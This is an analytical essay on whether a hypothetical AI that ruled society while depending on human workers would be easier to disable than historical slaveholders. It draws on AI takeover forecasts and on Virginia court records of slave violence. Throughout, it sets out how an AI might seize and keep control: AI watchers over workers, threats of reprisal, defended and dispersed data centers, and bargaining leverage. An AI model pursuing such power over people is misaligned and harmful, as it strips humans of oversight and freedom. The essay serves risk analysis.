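# Physical Vulnerability of AI Hardware Compared with the Bodies of Human Masters

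## The claim that an AI could rule workers it depends on

Every AI system in use today runs on machines that people power, cool, repair and eventually replace. Some researchers fear that a future AI, or many AIs acting together, could take control of society away from people. Perhaps an AI could do this while still depending on human workers, since slaveholders, landed aristocrats and colonial conquerors also lived on the work of people they ruled, and many of them ruled for generations. The need for human work may therefore be a weaker defense against an AI takeover than it appears.

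The precedent may fail for a physical reason. A slaveholding class was made up of many people in many houses, far more than any one group of slaves could reach. The largest AI models run in big buildings full of delicate equipment, and workers enter those buildings every day. Here, an *AI ruler* is a hypothetical AI or group of AIs that holds power over people while still needing their physical work. A *human master* is a member of a ruling group that lived on the forced labor of others.

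### What an AI physically consists of

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing its *weights*, the long list of numbers that training produced. Anyone with access to the file can copy it. To answer a question or steer a robot, the model needs a computer to load the weights and do arithmetic with them. Each working instance is called a *running copy*.

Large models need *AI chips*, specialized processors such as GPUs, to run. Several chips sit in a server, servers fill racks, and racks fill a data center. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that storage is cheap but that the leading chips of the time had only 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. A hypothetical model with 80 terabytes of weights would therefore need a thousand 80-gigabyte chips just to hold it. Developers can transfer many of a large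 model's skills to a smaller one, which needs fewer chips. Still, the surviving hardware can support only a limited number of running copies, its *capacity*, and copying files does not raise that number.

The chips turn their electricity into heat, so pumps, fans and chillers have to run whenever the chips do. Power arrives from the grid through substations and transformers, with batteries or generators as backup, and fiber-optic cables connect the building to its users and to other sites. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper about which regions can run AI for themselves, argues that control of AI depends on who can supply power, cooling, connections and daily operation, as well as on data and models. It also notes that operators can install computing equipment fairly quickly, while grids, substations and cooling systems take much longer to build, a difference that matters for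 repairs.

Data centers depend on the chip industry. Miners dig high-purity quartz, manufacturers turn it into silicon wafers, and chip factories, called fabs, use lithography machines to print circuits on the wafers with light. According to a post by the research group AI Impacts, a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Its replacement comes from a supply chain with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the know-how is unwritten, and engineers learn it from one another through apprenticeship.

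### The reassurance

The AI Impacts post uses these facts to answer a warning by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The post argues that if this happened in anything like present society, the AI would soon stop working too, because power plants would shut down and nobody would replace broken parts. Before killing everyone, an AI with long-term goals would have to prove that it could run the whole supply chain, and people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its intentions.

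The journalist Timothy B. Lee had similarly argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the same dependence from the industry's side. It says that data centers and power grids need constant work by electricians, utility crews and cooling technicians, and it proposes automating more of that work.

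The argument rules out an AI that kills everybody, but not one that rules the people it depends on. The AI Impacts post does consider an AI that enslaves or persuades the people with the necessary skills. It answers that the AI would need all of them to cooperate, which seems much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. That is a reason, perhaps a good one, to expect the AI to have difficulty, but it is no longer a claim that the AI would be destroying itself.

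### Self-sufficient AI and the number of workers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, uses the term "self-sufficient" for AIs that have ended this dependence. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 5, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power sources and robots that sustain them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Besides keeping the existing machines running, the AIs would have to repair their power supply and buildings, then mine, manufacture and build in order to grow.

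The definition depends on what AIs actually do in the economy as well as what they can do. If people still built and maintained the power plants, a population of very capable AIs might fail the test because nobody had put robots in those jobs. Cotra thinks this gap between what AIs can do and what they do would close fast, since AI companies and chip makers would race to automate. She wrote in January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

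AIs would need to become self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would not survive either. But Cotra adds that AI systems might plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She does not argue for this at length, and mentions it to warn against waiting until AIs are self-sufficient before taking precautions. The claim matters here because it implies that AIs could rule people before they could survive without them.

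Cotra and Lee argued about the timing in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in Asterisk magazine with its editor, Clara Collier. Cotra again puts self-sufficient AI at more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His doubts come from watching robots. Six years earlier, he had seen small delivery robots at George Mason University and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a good deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. A humanoid robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out will not replace a worker, however good its software is.

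Lee also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the work relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will learn unfamiliar tasks by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. She believes that present humanoid robots lack good brains more than good bodies, but Lee is not convinced that the bodies are close to good enough either.

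Cotra also describes a weaker milestone that is more relevant to the question of rule. In it, a thousand people sustain an AI population by unskilled physical labor, wearing cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee accepts that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has described a similar arrangement. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of their interview, unskilled workers build things while superintelligent AIs coach them over their phones, as a step toward a robot economy.

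Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how many people this would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with only thousands of humans filling the gaps. Lee is unsure of the exact figure but thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the remaining jobs are spread so widely. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, he says, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the work that the machine cannot. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, and Lee does not object. Nobody has counted, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls.

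Her reason is that an AI seeking control would face a very different problem if it needed a million workers than if it needed a thousand. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could supply the labor. Lee does not think people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece, and he hopes they would not. He gives no argument for that expectation, and historical evidence might show that he is wrong.

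### Why dependence may not protect the workers

In a later 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major part of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. A tractor, for example, does nothing without a farmer. But the amount of output lost is a poor guide to who would win a standoff, because the farmers would starve too.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as bargaining in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI works at full productivity only if humans receive at least x̄, the share needed to sustain their labor and infrastructure. Below that share, its productivity falls to a fraction θ, so θ = 0 means full dependence on humans and θ = 1 means none. If bargaining breaks down, humans lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI existed. Two other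 parameters describe the AI's strength. They are its bargaining power p, which includes factors such as patience and speed, and γ, the damage that conflict does to it relative to its maximum output.

An AI could need people completely without caring about them. As such an AI's bargaining power approaches the maximum, humans end up with either what they would have after a breakdown or what they need to keep working, whichever is larger. Either amount can be less than they had before AI.

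Suppose, for example, that AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands. In the model's formula, humans then need a third of all resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that 10% is enough to keep them working, and that a breakdown would cost them half their former well-being. An AI with enough bargaining power could offer them about 13% of the resources, which would leave them at half their old level, and they would do no better by refusing. The AI could impose these terms even though it could produce nothing without them. The result depends on the AI having great bargaining power, which the model assumes, and on humans having something to lose in a breakdown. It shows that dependence and subjection can occur together, but not that they are likely to.

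In the model, γ represents the AI's physical exposure. An AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as before only if its dependence on them plus its vulnerability to damage, (1 − θ) + γ, exceeds the share they need. Mohseni sets γ to zero for most of the results, so in those results the AI loses only human cooperation in a conflict. If workers can easily wreck data centers and the AI cannot soon rebuild them, setting γ to zero is too favorable to the AI.

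The paper also finds that when an AI can buy the same labor from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had after a breakdown, however badly the AI needs the labor. People who only follow instructions through an earpiece are easy to replace, unlike skilled fab engineers, so using earpieces could weaken workers even if the AI still needed millions of them.

People can also come to depend on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI but find it very hard to do, because its finance, medicine or logistics now relies on the system. Backup systems and people who remember the old methods would make this easier. *Takeover Not Required*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI risk, predicts that people will willingly hand over control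 of important systems and miss whatever short period remains for taking it back. On that account, workers who could stop the machines might not want to.

### The historical argument and the three questions

The historical argument is simple. Ruling groups have often depended on the labor of people who outnumbered them, and the dependence did not bring them down. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* repeats a broad version of it, that a small landowning class living off its property dominated almost all societies before the Industrial Revolution. (The essay then puts humans in the landowners' place and AIs in the peasants', but the premise works equally well the other way round.)

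In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes how a small group can come to rule people it depends on. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing new allies for the next fight, and argues that Cortés and Pizarro managed it without any godlike advantage in weapons. According to one comment on the talk, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. According to another, the Spanish afterwards governed through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labor. The Spanish depended heavily on the people they conquered, and local people did most of the enforcement.

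Those cases partly answer Lee's doubt about what people will put up with, because the people in them put up with a great deal. They are weaker evidence about machines, because the masters' bodies maintained themselves and a server does not. A planter could still eat, walk away or hire someone after all his slaves had left, but an AI without technicians would keep running only until something important broke.

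The main physical reason to doubt the parallel comes from Shulman's 2023 interview. He argues that however clever AIs become, their servers can be physically destroyed until the AIs have an independent base or control society. Large server farms are few enough to identify, and Shulman expects the AIs to be most vulnerable early on. But when Patel asked whether the long supply chain would make a hostile AI easy to disrupt, Shulman called it only a relative weakness, since smaller chips could be dispersed. An AI ruler would also fall under his exception for AIs that control society. By definition, it already holds power over the people who might do the damage, and it could presumably have other people guard the servers.

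*Exposure* is how easily workers can disable the ruler they serve. It depends on the answers to three questions, which apply to both human masters and machines.

Some workers can reach the ruler more easily than others. A cook in a slaveholder's house could reach that slaveholder every day but could rarely reach the master of the next estate. A data center technician handles servers as part of the job, while a lineman may get no closer than the substation. Guards and locked doors reduce access in both cases. Cameras on the workers' heads would reduce it further, because the AI could watch each task as it happened.

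Killing a slaveholder removed one person and left the class in place. Wrecking a data center stops every copy of an AI running there, perhaps a very large number, but does not affect copies running elsewhere or weights stored in another city. Spreading copies across sites helps only to the extent that the sites can fail separately. A *common cause*, meaning a single event or a shared dependency such as a regional power grid, can disable many sites at once, just as an epidemic can strike many households of a ruling class.

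When a master died, an heir could take over the estate and its slaves without asking the slaves for anything. An AI ruler could likewise restart a stored model on spare chips without asking its workers. Once the spare chips ran out, it would need people to make and install transformers, servers and new GPUs. Whether that gives the workers a hold over the AI depends on who those people are. If a workforce in another country is willing to do the repairs, the first workforce gains only the time the repairs take.

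## Theory of what makes a ruler easy or hard to disable

Philosophers have long written about the physical weakness of rulers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal by nature because even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He accepted that some people are stronger than others, but thought that no advantage in strength was large enough to keep anyone safe. Hobbes pointed out that a man locks his doors when he goes to sleep, and locks his chests even in his own house, which shows what he thinks of his servants and children.

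Hobbes's claim of equality rests on the facts that each person has one body, that it has to sleep, and that a single act can kill it. An AI ruler has no such body. A technician could shut down a server more easily than a cook could kill a master, since the server does not resist, but the AI may be running on thousands of other servers. That equality therefore holds between a worker and one machine but not between a worker and the whole AI. It also does not hold between a slave and a whole class of slaveholders, because Hobbes was comparing individuals. An AI with many running copies is more like that class than like any one slaveholder.

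Hobbes thought that people were even more equal in mind than in body. He wrote that practical judgment comes from experience, and that equal time gives equal experience to everyone who attends to the same things. But an AI that ran a thousand copies at once and pooled what they learned would gain more experience than a person in the same time. Workers facing such an AI might still be able to break things but be badly outmatched at plotting.

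He also did not expect mutual vulnerability to make people peaceful. People who can kill each other distrust each other, and the safest course for each is to subdue the others first. By this reasoning, an AI whose machines were easy to wreck would have more reason to control its workers. The philosopher Bales (2024) likewise writes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that an AI might seek power over people to use their labor and to stop them from threatening it. But Bales adds that force is risky because people would probably retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut the system down, and would use any AIs they still controlled. An AI might do better to pay for labor than to compel it.

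Bales also doubts that the situation would necessarily arise. An AI that ruled people for their labor would have to be strong enough to dominate them but weak enough to need them, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Perhaps any AI capable of taking control would gain little from human work and have little to fear from human anger. The long supply chain behind AI chips is a reason to think the zone exists, since planning a takeover takes very different skills from repairing a lithography machine.

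### How a few people govern many

A ruler is usually much harder to kill than the equality of bodies suggests, because other people protect him. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that because the governed always have the greater force, rulers have only opinion to support them. People obey because they think the government serves their interests, or because they think the ruler has a right to power. Fear is secondary, since a tyrant's own bodily force reaches "but a small way", and anyone who fears him mostly fears what others will do on his orders. Even a Roman emperor who could drive his ordinary subjects like animals had to persuade his guards to obey him.

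The French writer La Boétie had made a similar point more angrily in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550. He wrote that the tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and borrows from his subjects the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. If they stop supporting him, he will fall without being touched, like a great statue that has lost its pedestal.

An AI ruler fits this description only in part. It would not need people to watch its subjects, since cameras are cheap and software can monitor the footage. If it also had armed machines, it would not have to persuade human guards, and Hume's premise that force is always on the side of the governed would fail. But it would still need people to replace worn parts in its servers and armed machines. La Boétie's remedy of withdrawing support might therefore work better on an AI than on a king, who loses his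 power when everyone deserts him but can go on living.

La Boétie also explained why people seldom try the remedy. Five or six men keep the tyrant in power, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand profit under the six hundred, until millions of people have some stake in the tyranny. The people closest to the ruler have the best access to him and the most to lose if he falls, but they are also the most dangerous to him. La Boétie thought that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

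Some modern research supports his view of the inner circle. The economist Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) cites work by Milan Svolik finding that leaders' vulnerability to their closest supporters may be the main factor in how long autocratic regimes last. Myerson himself studies how a leader can make believable promises to the captains who put him in power. An AI ruler would have this problem with its technicians. It could offer them high pay, but they would have to believe the pay would continue after robots learned to do their jobs.

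People further from the center face a different difficulty, which economists call the collective action problem. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, explains that when a large group would share a benefit, each member gains it whether or not he helps, while his own effort cannot secure it. Small groups do better because they can reward members who contribute. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) applied this reasoning to revolt. Suppose freedom is worth a thousand months' wages to a worker, and joining a revolt raises its chance of success by one in 100,000. His expected gain from joining is a hundredth of a month's wages, and even a small risk of punishment outweighs it.

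Concern for others can make a large difference, although Tullock believed it would make little, since one person adds just as little to the common good. If the worker gives each of a million fellow workers 1% of the weight he gives himself, the expected gain rises to about a hundred months' wages. The paradox therefore explains only why selfish people stay at home.

Concentrated hardware could make the problem smaller, because one person may be able to do great damage. If a hundred people work at a site and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to act, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is willing. If disabling the site takes five people, the chance of having enough willing people falls to 0.3%. The same reasoning applies to a household with one master and many servants. In both cases, however, success in one place frees nobody while the ruler holds the others. Workers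 would still have to coordinate between sites, and each could leave the risk to somebody else.

### Twenty sites and twenty people

Running at many sites can make an AI much harder to disable completely. If an AI runs at twenty sites of equal size, and workers disable each one with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the chance that they disable all twenty is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. On average, though, they would disable ten sites and so remove half of the AI's capacity.

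The AI's ability to keep ruling may matter more than its survival somewhere. An AI that is almost impossible to eliminate can still be easy to overthrow if it needs many sites to rule. In the example, if any five of the twenty sites are enough to keep control, the AI falls below that number in only about 0.6% of revolts. If it needs twelve, perhaps because watching and directing millions of people takes a lot of computing, it falls short about 75% of the time.

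These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the sites fail independently. If there is also a 5% chance that a common cause disables every site at once, such as a fault in software that all the sites run, the chance of total loss rises to about 5%, roughly fifty thousand times higher than before. The average loss rises only from ten sites to ten and a half. Building twenty more sites would reduce the chance of losing them all to independent failures to about one in a trillion, but it would not reduce the 5% chance of losing them all to a common cause.

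Within a single site, however, the servers stop if any one essential service stops. If a site needs five systems and each works 90% of the time, the site works only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. A fully independent spare for each system would raise that to about 95%.

Shared systems connect the two calculations. If twenty sites each work 59% of the time and share no systems, the chance that all twenty are down at once is about 1 in 57 million. If one of the five systems is a power grid that serves them all, that chance rises to about 10%. Each site still works 59% of the time, so an operator who looked only at the records of single sites would not see the difference.

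The same mathematics applies to people, and it favors neither human bodies nor AI hardware. If twenty slaveholders each have an independent, even chance of dying in a revolt, ten die on average, as with the sites, and the chance that all twenty die is about one in a million. A 5% chance of a common cause of death, such as a fire at a wedding they all attend, would raise that risk to about 5%. Each body is also a chain of parts that must all work, including the heart and the liver.

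Any advantage depends on the values put into the calculation. Twenty slaveholders on separate estates drank from different wells, so it is hard to think of a single act by workers that would have killed them all. Twenty data centers might run the same model, buy the same cooling equipment and take power from two or three grids, which makes machines look more exposed to a single act. However, guards and locked doors might make the chance of losing any one site much lower than 0.5, in which case either group could be harder to disable.

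Replacement changes the result even more. Suppose that there is one revolt a year, and that each revolt has a 50% chance of disabling each remaining site, again independently. If nobody repairs any sites, there is a 53% chance that none of the twenty is left after five years. If workers somewhere restore every site between revolts, the chance that any of the five revolts disables all twenty is only about five in a million. Replacement matters in the same way for a ruling class, which dies out if it finds no heirs. The speed of repair matters too. If a site runs for an average of one year before workers disable it, and repairs take another year, it is running half of the time. If repairs take a month, it is running 92% of the time.

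### Switched off and dead

A wounded master can heal with rest and food, and he can flee or hide if he hears of a plot. A data center stays in one place and needs someone else to repair it. But a master's death is permanent, while an operator can restart a server that has lost power for a month, though it may need some repairs first, and can restore a lost file from a backup.

"Switched off" can therefore mean that workers have paused an AI, wrecked the hardware it runs on or erased every copy of its weights. Only the last of these is much like killing a person. If the weights survive on a disk but there are no chips to run them, the AI still exists but can do nothing to restore itself, and its return depends entirely on somebody else wanting it back. No human ruler has been in that condition. An exiled king is perhaps the nearest parallel, but even he can write letters and raise money.

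The workers might find an AI easier to stop than a human master but harder to get rid of permanently. If it stays off for long enough, other people can take over its offices and its guards. But the workers would still have to worry about every surviving copy, and about anyone with enough hardware and a reason to run one.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI systems do not age and that, if someone stored copies in many places, accidents and assassinations would not end them either. A regime run by such systems would therefore avoid the problem of succession, in which a new leader may want different things from the old one. An AI that kept learning might still change its aims over time, but the essay suggests that the regime could bring back an early version, give it the facts it needed and ask it to judge.

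A slave who killed a cruel master might get a milder heir, whereas restoring an AI from a file would bring back the same ruler with the same aims every time.

It is less clear how much human regimes lose when their rulers die. The essay cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites a contrary analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power before old age would end their rule, so an AI ruler would gain little from not aging, though it might gain more from being safe from assassination.

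The essay's strongest claims also assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, whose own AI systems do every job its survival requires. People could not seriously harm such an institution by refusing to act, whereas an AI ruler that still needs human workers is by definition vulnerable to their refusal. Copying therefore protects the AI's goals and knowledge, but not its hold on power while it depends on people to keep the machines working.

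Stored information has the same weak point as the twenty sites. According to the essay, keeping several copies of data makes random errors very unlikely to spoil it, as long as the errors are independent. A meteor that hits the computer would destroy every copy inside it. If there are also copies in other cities, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. The essay's main uncertainty about rebellion is cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is very centralized.

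### Defended sites, watched workers and threats

An AI ruler could also try to keep workers from reaching anything important. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers the objection that people could unplug a hostile AI. He accepts that if AIs openly turned on humanity while most servers were in a few areas, people could attack those areas and greatly reduce the AIs' numbers. He argues that the AIs would therefore want their own property, human allies, and enough destructive power to make people hesitate to attack, as many fairly small countries have today.

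He takes little comfort from the objection because there could be so many AIs. Assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036, he estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. But the copies all need hardware, so workers who disabled half of the hardware would also disable roughly half of the copies.

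Karnofsky is mostly concerned with attacks from outside. Walls and treaties that might stop an army do not stop an electrician who works inside. La Boétie described the same problem at the palace gate, where archers turned away poorly dressed, unarmed people but let in the well-armed men who could carry out a plot. A defended site is safe from its own staff only if the AI can trust them, watch them or do without them.

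Watching potential attackers is the more promising reply. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses assigning one loyal AI to every person who might cause trouble, and expects this to catch almost any serious attempt. A watcher with the same aims as the ruler would not take bribes or look away out of sympathy, as a human overseer might. Surveillance also works against both of Hobbes's methods, since it exposes secret plots and makes it dangerous to talk to possible allies. If it reduced the chance of losing each site from 50% to 5%, an AI ruler with 20 sites would lose one on average instead of ten.

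The cost of watching workers depends on how many there are. Renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together may match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. At that price, giving each of ten million workers an AI watcher would cost $100 million an hour, while watching a thousand workers would cost $10,000 an hour. The essay predicts that prices will fall a long way. But the watchers run on the hardware they are guarding, so a large enough failure would leave the AI unable to watch workers just when they had the best chance to act.

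Surveillance is also better at catching what people do than what they fail to do. A camera can record a technician damaging a machine, but it is less useful for judging whether a repair took three days because it was hard or because the technician was stalling, especially if the technician knows more about the job than the watcher does. A very capable AI might know as much as the technician, but one that still depended on unwritten human skills would sometimes know less.

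Threats of reprisal add to the collective action problem by making it more dangerous to join a revolt. If the punishment falls on a whole group, the other workers also have a reason to stop the rebel themselves. Slaveholders relied on such threats too. But a ruler that carries one out loses some of the labor it was trying to protect. An AI that killed ten technicians for every damaged server would soon have more damaged servers, because fewer technicians would be left to maintain them. It would lose less by carrying out the threat against workers who only followed instructions through an earpiece, since they would be easier to replace.

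A threat also needs somebody to carry it out afterwards. If workers disable one of an AI's twenty sites, the AI can still organize the punishment from the other nineteen, just as a murdered slaveholder's neighbors could punish his killers. But if a common cause disables all twenty, the AI cannot punish anyone until somebody restarts it. The threat of reprisal is therefore weakest against the kind of event that would end the AI's rule completely, although workers might still fear its human allies.

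If the workers' homes, hospitals and water pumps ran on the same grid as the data centers, the AI might not need threats to stop them from cutting the power. A blackout would hurt the workers too, perhaps sooner, because a data center may have generators when a family has none. The shared grid protects the AI against a general blackout, but much less against an act that stops only the servers. People might still hesitate to do that if they had come to rely on the AI itself, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns. People have lived without electricity for most of history, many of them miserably, but a chip stops as soon as it loses power.

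### Killing the people who keep it running

The most extreme threat an AI could make would be to kill everyone. In an AI Impacts post, Jeffrey Heninger argues that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself, and he describes that outcome as a form of murder-suicide. An AI that meant to survive could not carry out the threat while it still needed people, and workers who understood this would have reason to defy it. Better robots would not end that need at once, because even people with good hands take years to learn a skilled trade.

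The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares whether it survives. Heninger admits that it might not, and that some people have killed others knowing that they would die too. A reader commenting on the post argues that Heninger overstates the AI's difficulties because he does not try to solve them from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions.

Heninger's argument limits how far an AI ruler could go, but it doesn't rule out smaller reprisals. If ten million people keep the machines running, an AI could kill a thousand of them and lose only one worker in ten thousand, though the damage would be greater if the thousand included most of the engineers who understood some essential machine. Slaveholders could likewise kill some slaves and live off the work of the rest.

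The limit would also change over time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), a paper about machine industry in space, argues that an AI's dependence on resources under human control is a matter of degree and could fall in stages as machines took over more of their own supply chain. At each stage, the AI would lose less by punishing its remaining human workers and would have fewer of them to watch. Those workers might become more powerful for a while if only they could still do some necessary job, and they would know that the AI was trying to replace them.

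## Court records and statistics on masters and rulers who were killed

Slaveholders ate what enslaved people cooked and slept in rooms that enslaved people could enter. This gave their cooks, nurses and valets the access that Hobbes's argument requires. Court records from Virginia, the largest slave society in North America at the time, give some idea of how often enslaved people used that access to kill.

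In *The Shape of the Shackles* (1988), the historian Philip Schwarz drew on more than 4,000 trials of enslaved people between 1705 and 1865. Those convicted had killed at least 199 white people, 98 other slaves and 14 free black people. Another 160 had poisoned somebody or made others fear they had. More than 211 had physically attacked white people, and 149 had used arson against them. Arson is probably the nearest thing in these records to wrecking a ruler's machines, and it was almost as common as killing white people.

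### A rough yearly rate

Over 160 years, 199 killings average about 1.2 a year. Calculating a risk from that requires the number of slaveholders, which is much easier to find for the end of the period than for the beginning. According to *1860 Census Population*, a transcription of the census tables, Virginia had 52,128 slaveholders and 490,865 enslaved people in 1860. If the number of slaveholders had been the same throughout the period, enslaved people would have killed 2.4 white people a year for every 100,000 slaveholders.

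That rate is too low, because Virginia had far fewer slaveholders for most of the period than in 1860. The first federal census, in 1790, counted about 293,000 enslaved people there, and only a small fraction of that number lived there in 1706. If the average number of slaveholders was half the 1860 figure, the rate doubles to about 4.8 per 100,000, close to the recent US homicide rate.

But Schwarz counted white victims, not just masters, so his 199 may include overseers, children and neighbors. If it also includes the roughly 55 white people whom Nat Turner's rebels killed in August 1831, that one revolt accounts for more than a quarter of the total. The risk to slaveholders from the people they held was therefore lower than the rate suggests.

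Taylor (2023), in *Brooding over Bloody Revenge*, a study of enslaved women who killed their owners, gives reasons to think the records omit many of these killings. Fire and water destroyed many trial papers. Local authorities kept such killings out of the newspapers, and before separate slave courts existed, owners often punished or sold the killers themselves. One scholar counted nearly 200 enslaved women executed by American authorities between 1681 and 1865. Taylor thinks hundreds, and possibly more than a thousand, committed or plotted deadly violence against their owners.

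Some killers must also have passed off a death as an accident. In Kentucky in 1812, a woman named Charlotte killed her mistress and then ran to a neighbor for help, saying the mistress was unwell and later that she had fallen into the fire. Charlotte confessed and was hanged. If people had believed her first story, the case would never have reached a court.

Nonfatal attacks were much easier to overlook. In *Women of Violence*, Shearer (2023) retells an interview from the late 1920s with a man who had been enslaved in Tennessee. His sister had struck their enslaver on the head with a hoe after he threatened to send her to Mississippi. The enslaver said that she had almost killed him, but he did nothing to her. Because masters who survived could choose not to report an attack, Schwarz's figure of 211 attacks is probably a much worse undercount than his figure of 199 killings.

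If only one killing in ten reached a Virginia court, and the average number of slaveholders was half the 1860 number, the rate would be about 48 killings a year per 100,000 slaveholders. At that rate, someone who held slaves for thirty years would have had about a 1.4% chance of being killed by an enslaved person. That is probably an overestimate, because Taylor's highest guess is only about five times the number of known executions and includes plots that killed nobody.

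The records also contain errors in the other direction, because frightened judges could convict innocent people. Schwarz does not claim that any particular defendant was guilty. The poisoning cases are the least reliable, because for most of the period doctors had no good way to tell poison from disease. Even if all 160 were separate killings of white people, they would add only one death a year.

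Even after these corrections, the rate doesn't measure how hard masters were to kill, because it also depends on how many people tried, and most people who could have tried never did. Likewise, if an AI ruler's technicians rarely damaged its machines, the machines might be sturdy, or they might be fragile and the technicians too afraid to damage them.

### A class spread over hundreds of thousands of households

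The same census transcription gives 393,975 slaveholders and 3,950,528 enslaved people for the whole country in 1860, or about ten enslaved people for each slaveholder. A separate compilation, *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*, puts the number of slaveholders at 385,000, about 2% lower. It also reports that nearly half of all slaveholders held fewer than five people and that 88% held fewer than twenty.

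*An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson, 2025) explains that officials told census-takers in 1850 to list as the owner the person whose family or plantation employed the enslaved person. The "owner" in these counts could therefore be an employer or a caretaker rather than the holder of legal title. This makes the counts better for measuring exposure, because a hired cook could reach the family she cooked for, but perhaps not the owner who collected her wages.

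Chiswick and Robinson also cite the historian James Oakes, who found that most slaveholders owned five people or fewer, while most enslaved people lived in groups of more than twenty. A typical master therefore had few potential attackers at home. If each enslaved person had a 1% chance of being willing to kill, as in the earlier example, a master of four people would face a 4% chance that at least one was willing, and a master of forty would face a 33% chance.

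To kill 1% of Virginia's slaveholders in 1860, enslaved people would have had to kill 521 of them, in hundreds of separate houses. At the recorded rate of killings, that would have taken about 420 years, and heirs would have replaced the dead much faster.

Colleges, churches, state governments and companies also owned slaves, according to research by Jennifer Oast that Chiswick and Robinson summarize. These masters had no body to attack, and killing a college's president would not have ended the college's ownership of its slaves. An AI with many running copies is more like the college than a planter in this respect, though unlike the college it needs electricity to keep operating.

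Some slaveholders also had a large free population on their side. In Virginia in 1860, free people outnumbered enslaved people by more than two to one, and most supported the masters even though about three quarters of free families held no slaves. In South Carolina, however, enslaved people made up 57% of the population, and they were a far larger majority in Jamaica and Saint-Domingue, where revolts went much further. An AI ruler without many willing human allies would be worse placed than Virginia's masters.

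### What protected a master at home

Patrols did little to protect a master in his own house. According to Schwarz, Virginia's patrollers served mostly at weekends and concentrated on the largest plantations, where a few men could watch many people. They threatened runaways and people going to secret meetings, but he judges that they were of virtually no use against killing, poisoning or arson, because most such acts happened on a plantation or came without warning.

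The killer's main difficulty came after the killing. A former slave recalled that "the white man was the slave's jail." Someone who killed a master at night faced a county full of free people the next day, and they had good reason to hunt him. If he ran, a 1691 law could make him an outlaw, whom designated people could kill without legal risk.

Legislators also made it harder for enslaved people to act together, which Olson and Tullock would have expected to be difficult anyway. A 1680 law banned certain meetings on the grounds that enslaved people used feasts and burials as a pretext to gather in large numbers. From 1723, five or more enslaved people who conspired to murder someone faced a mandatory death sentence. After 1692, county notables tried capital cases without a jury because the legislature wanted punishment quick enough to frighten others.

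Courts condemned at least 555 enslaved people to death between 1706 and 1784, and the state executed 628 between 1785 and 1865. Together, that is about six for every white person killed in Schwarz's count. About a third of those condemned or executed had been convicted of property crimes.

Owners lost money when their slaves were hanged, so they had a reason to hide slaves' crimes. From 1705 Virginia removed much of that reason by compensating the owners of condemned slaves. The public treasury in effect covered part of the cost of using executions to terrorize slaves, and a planter could spend the compensation on another slave.

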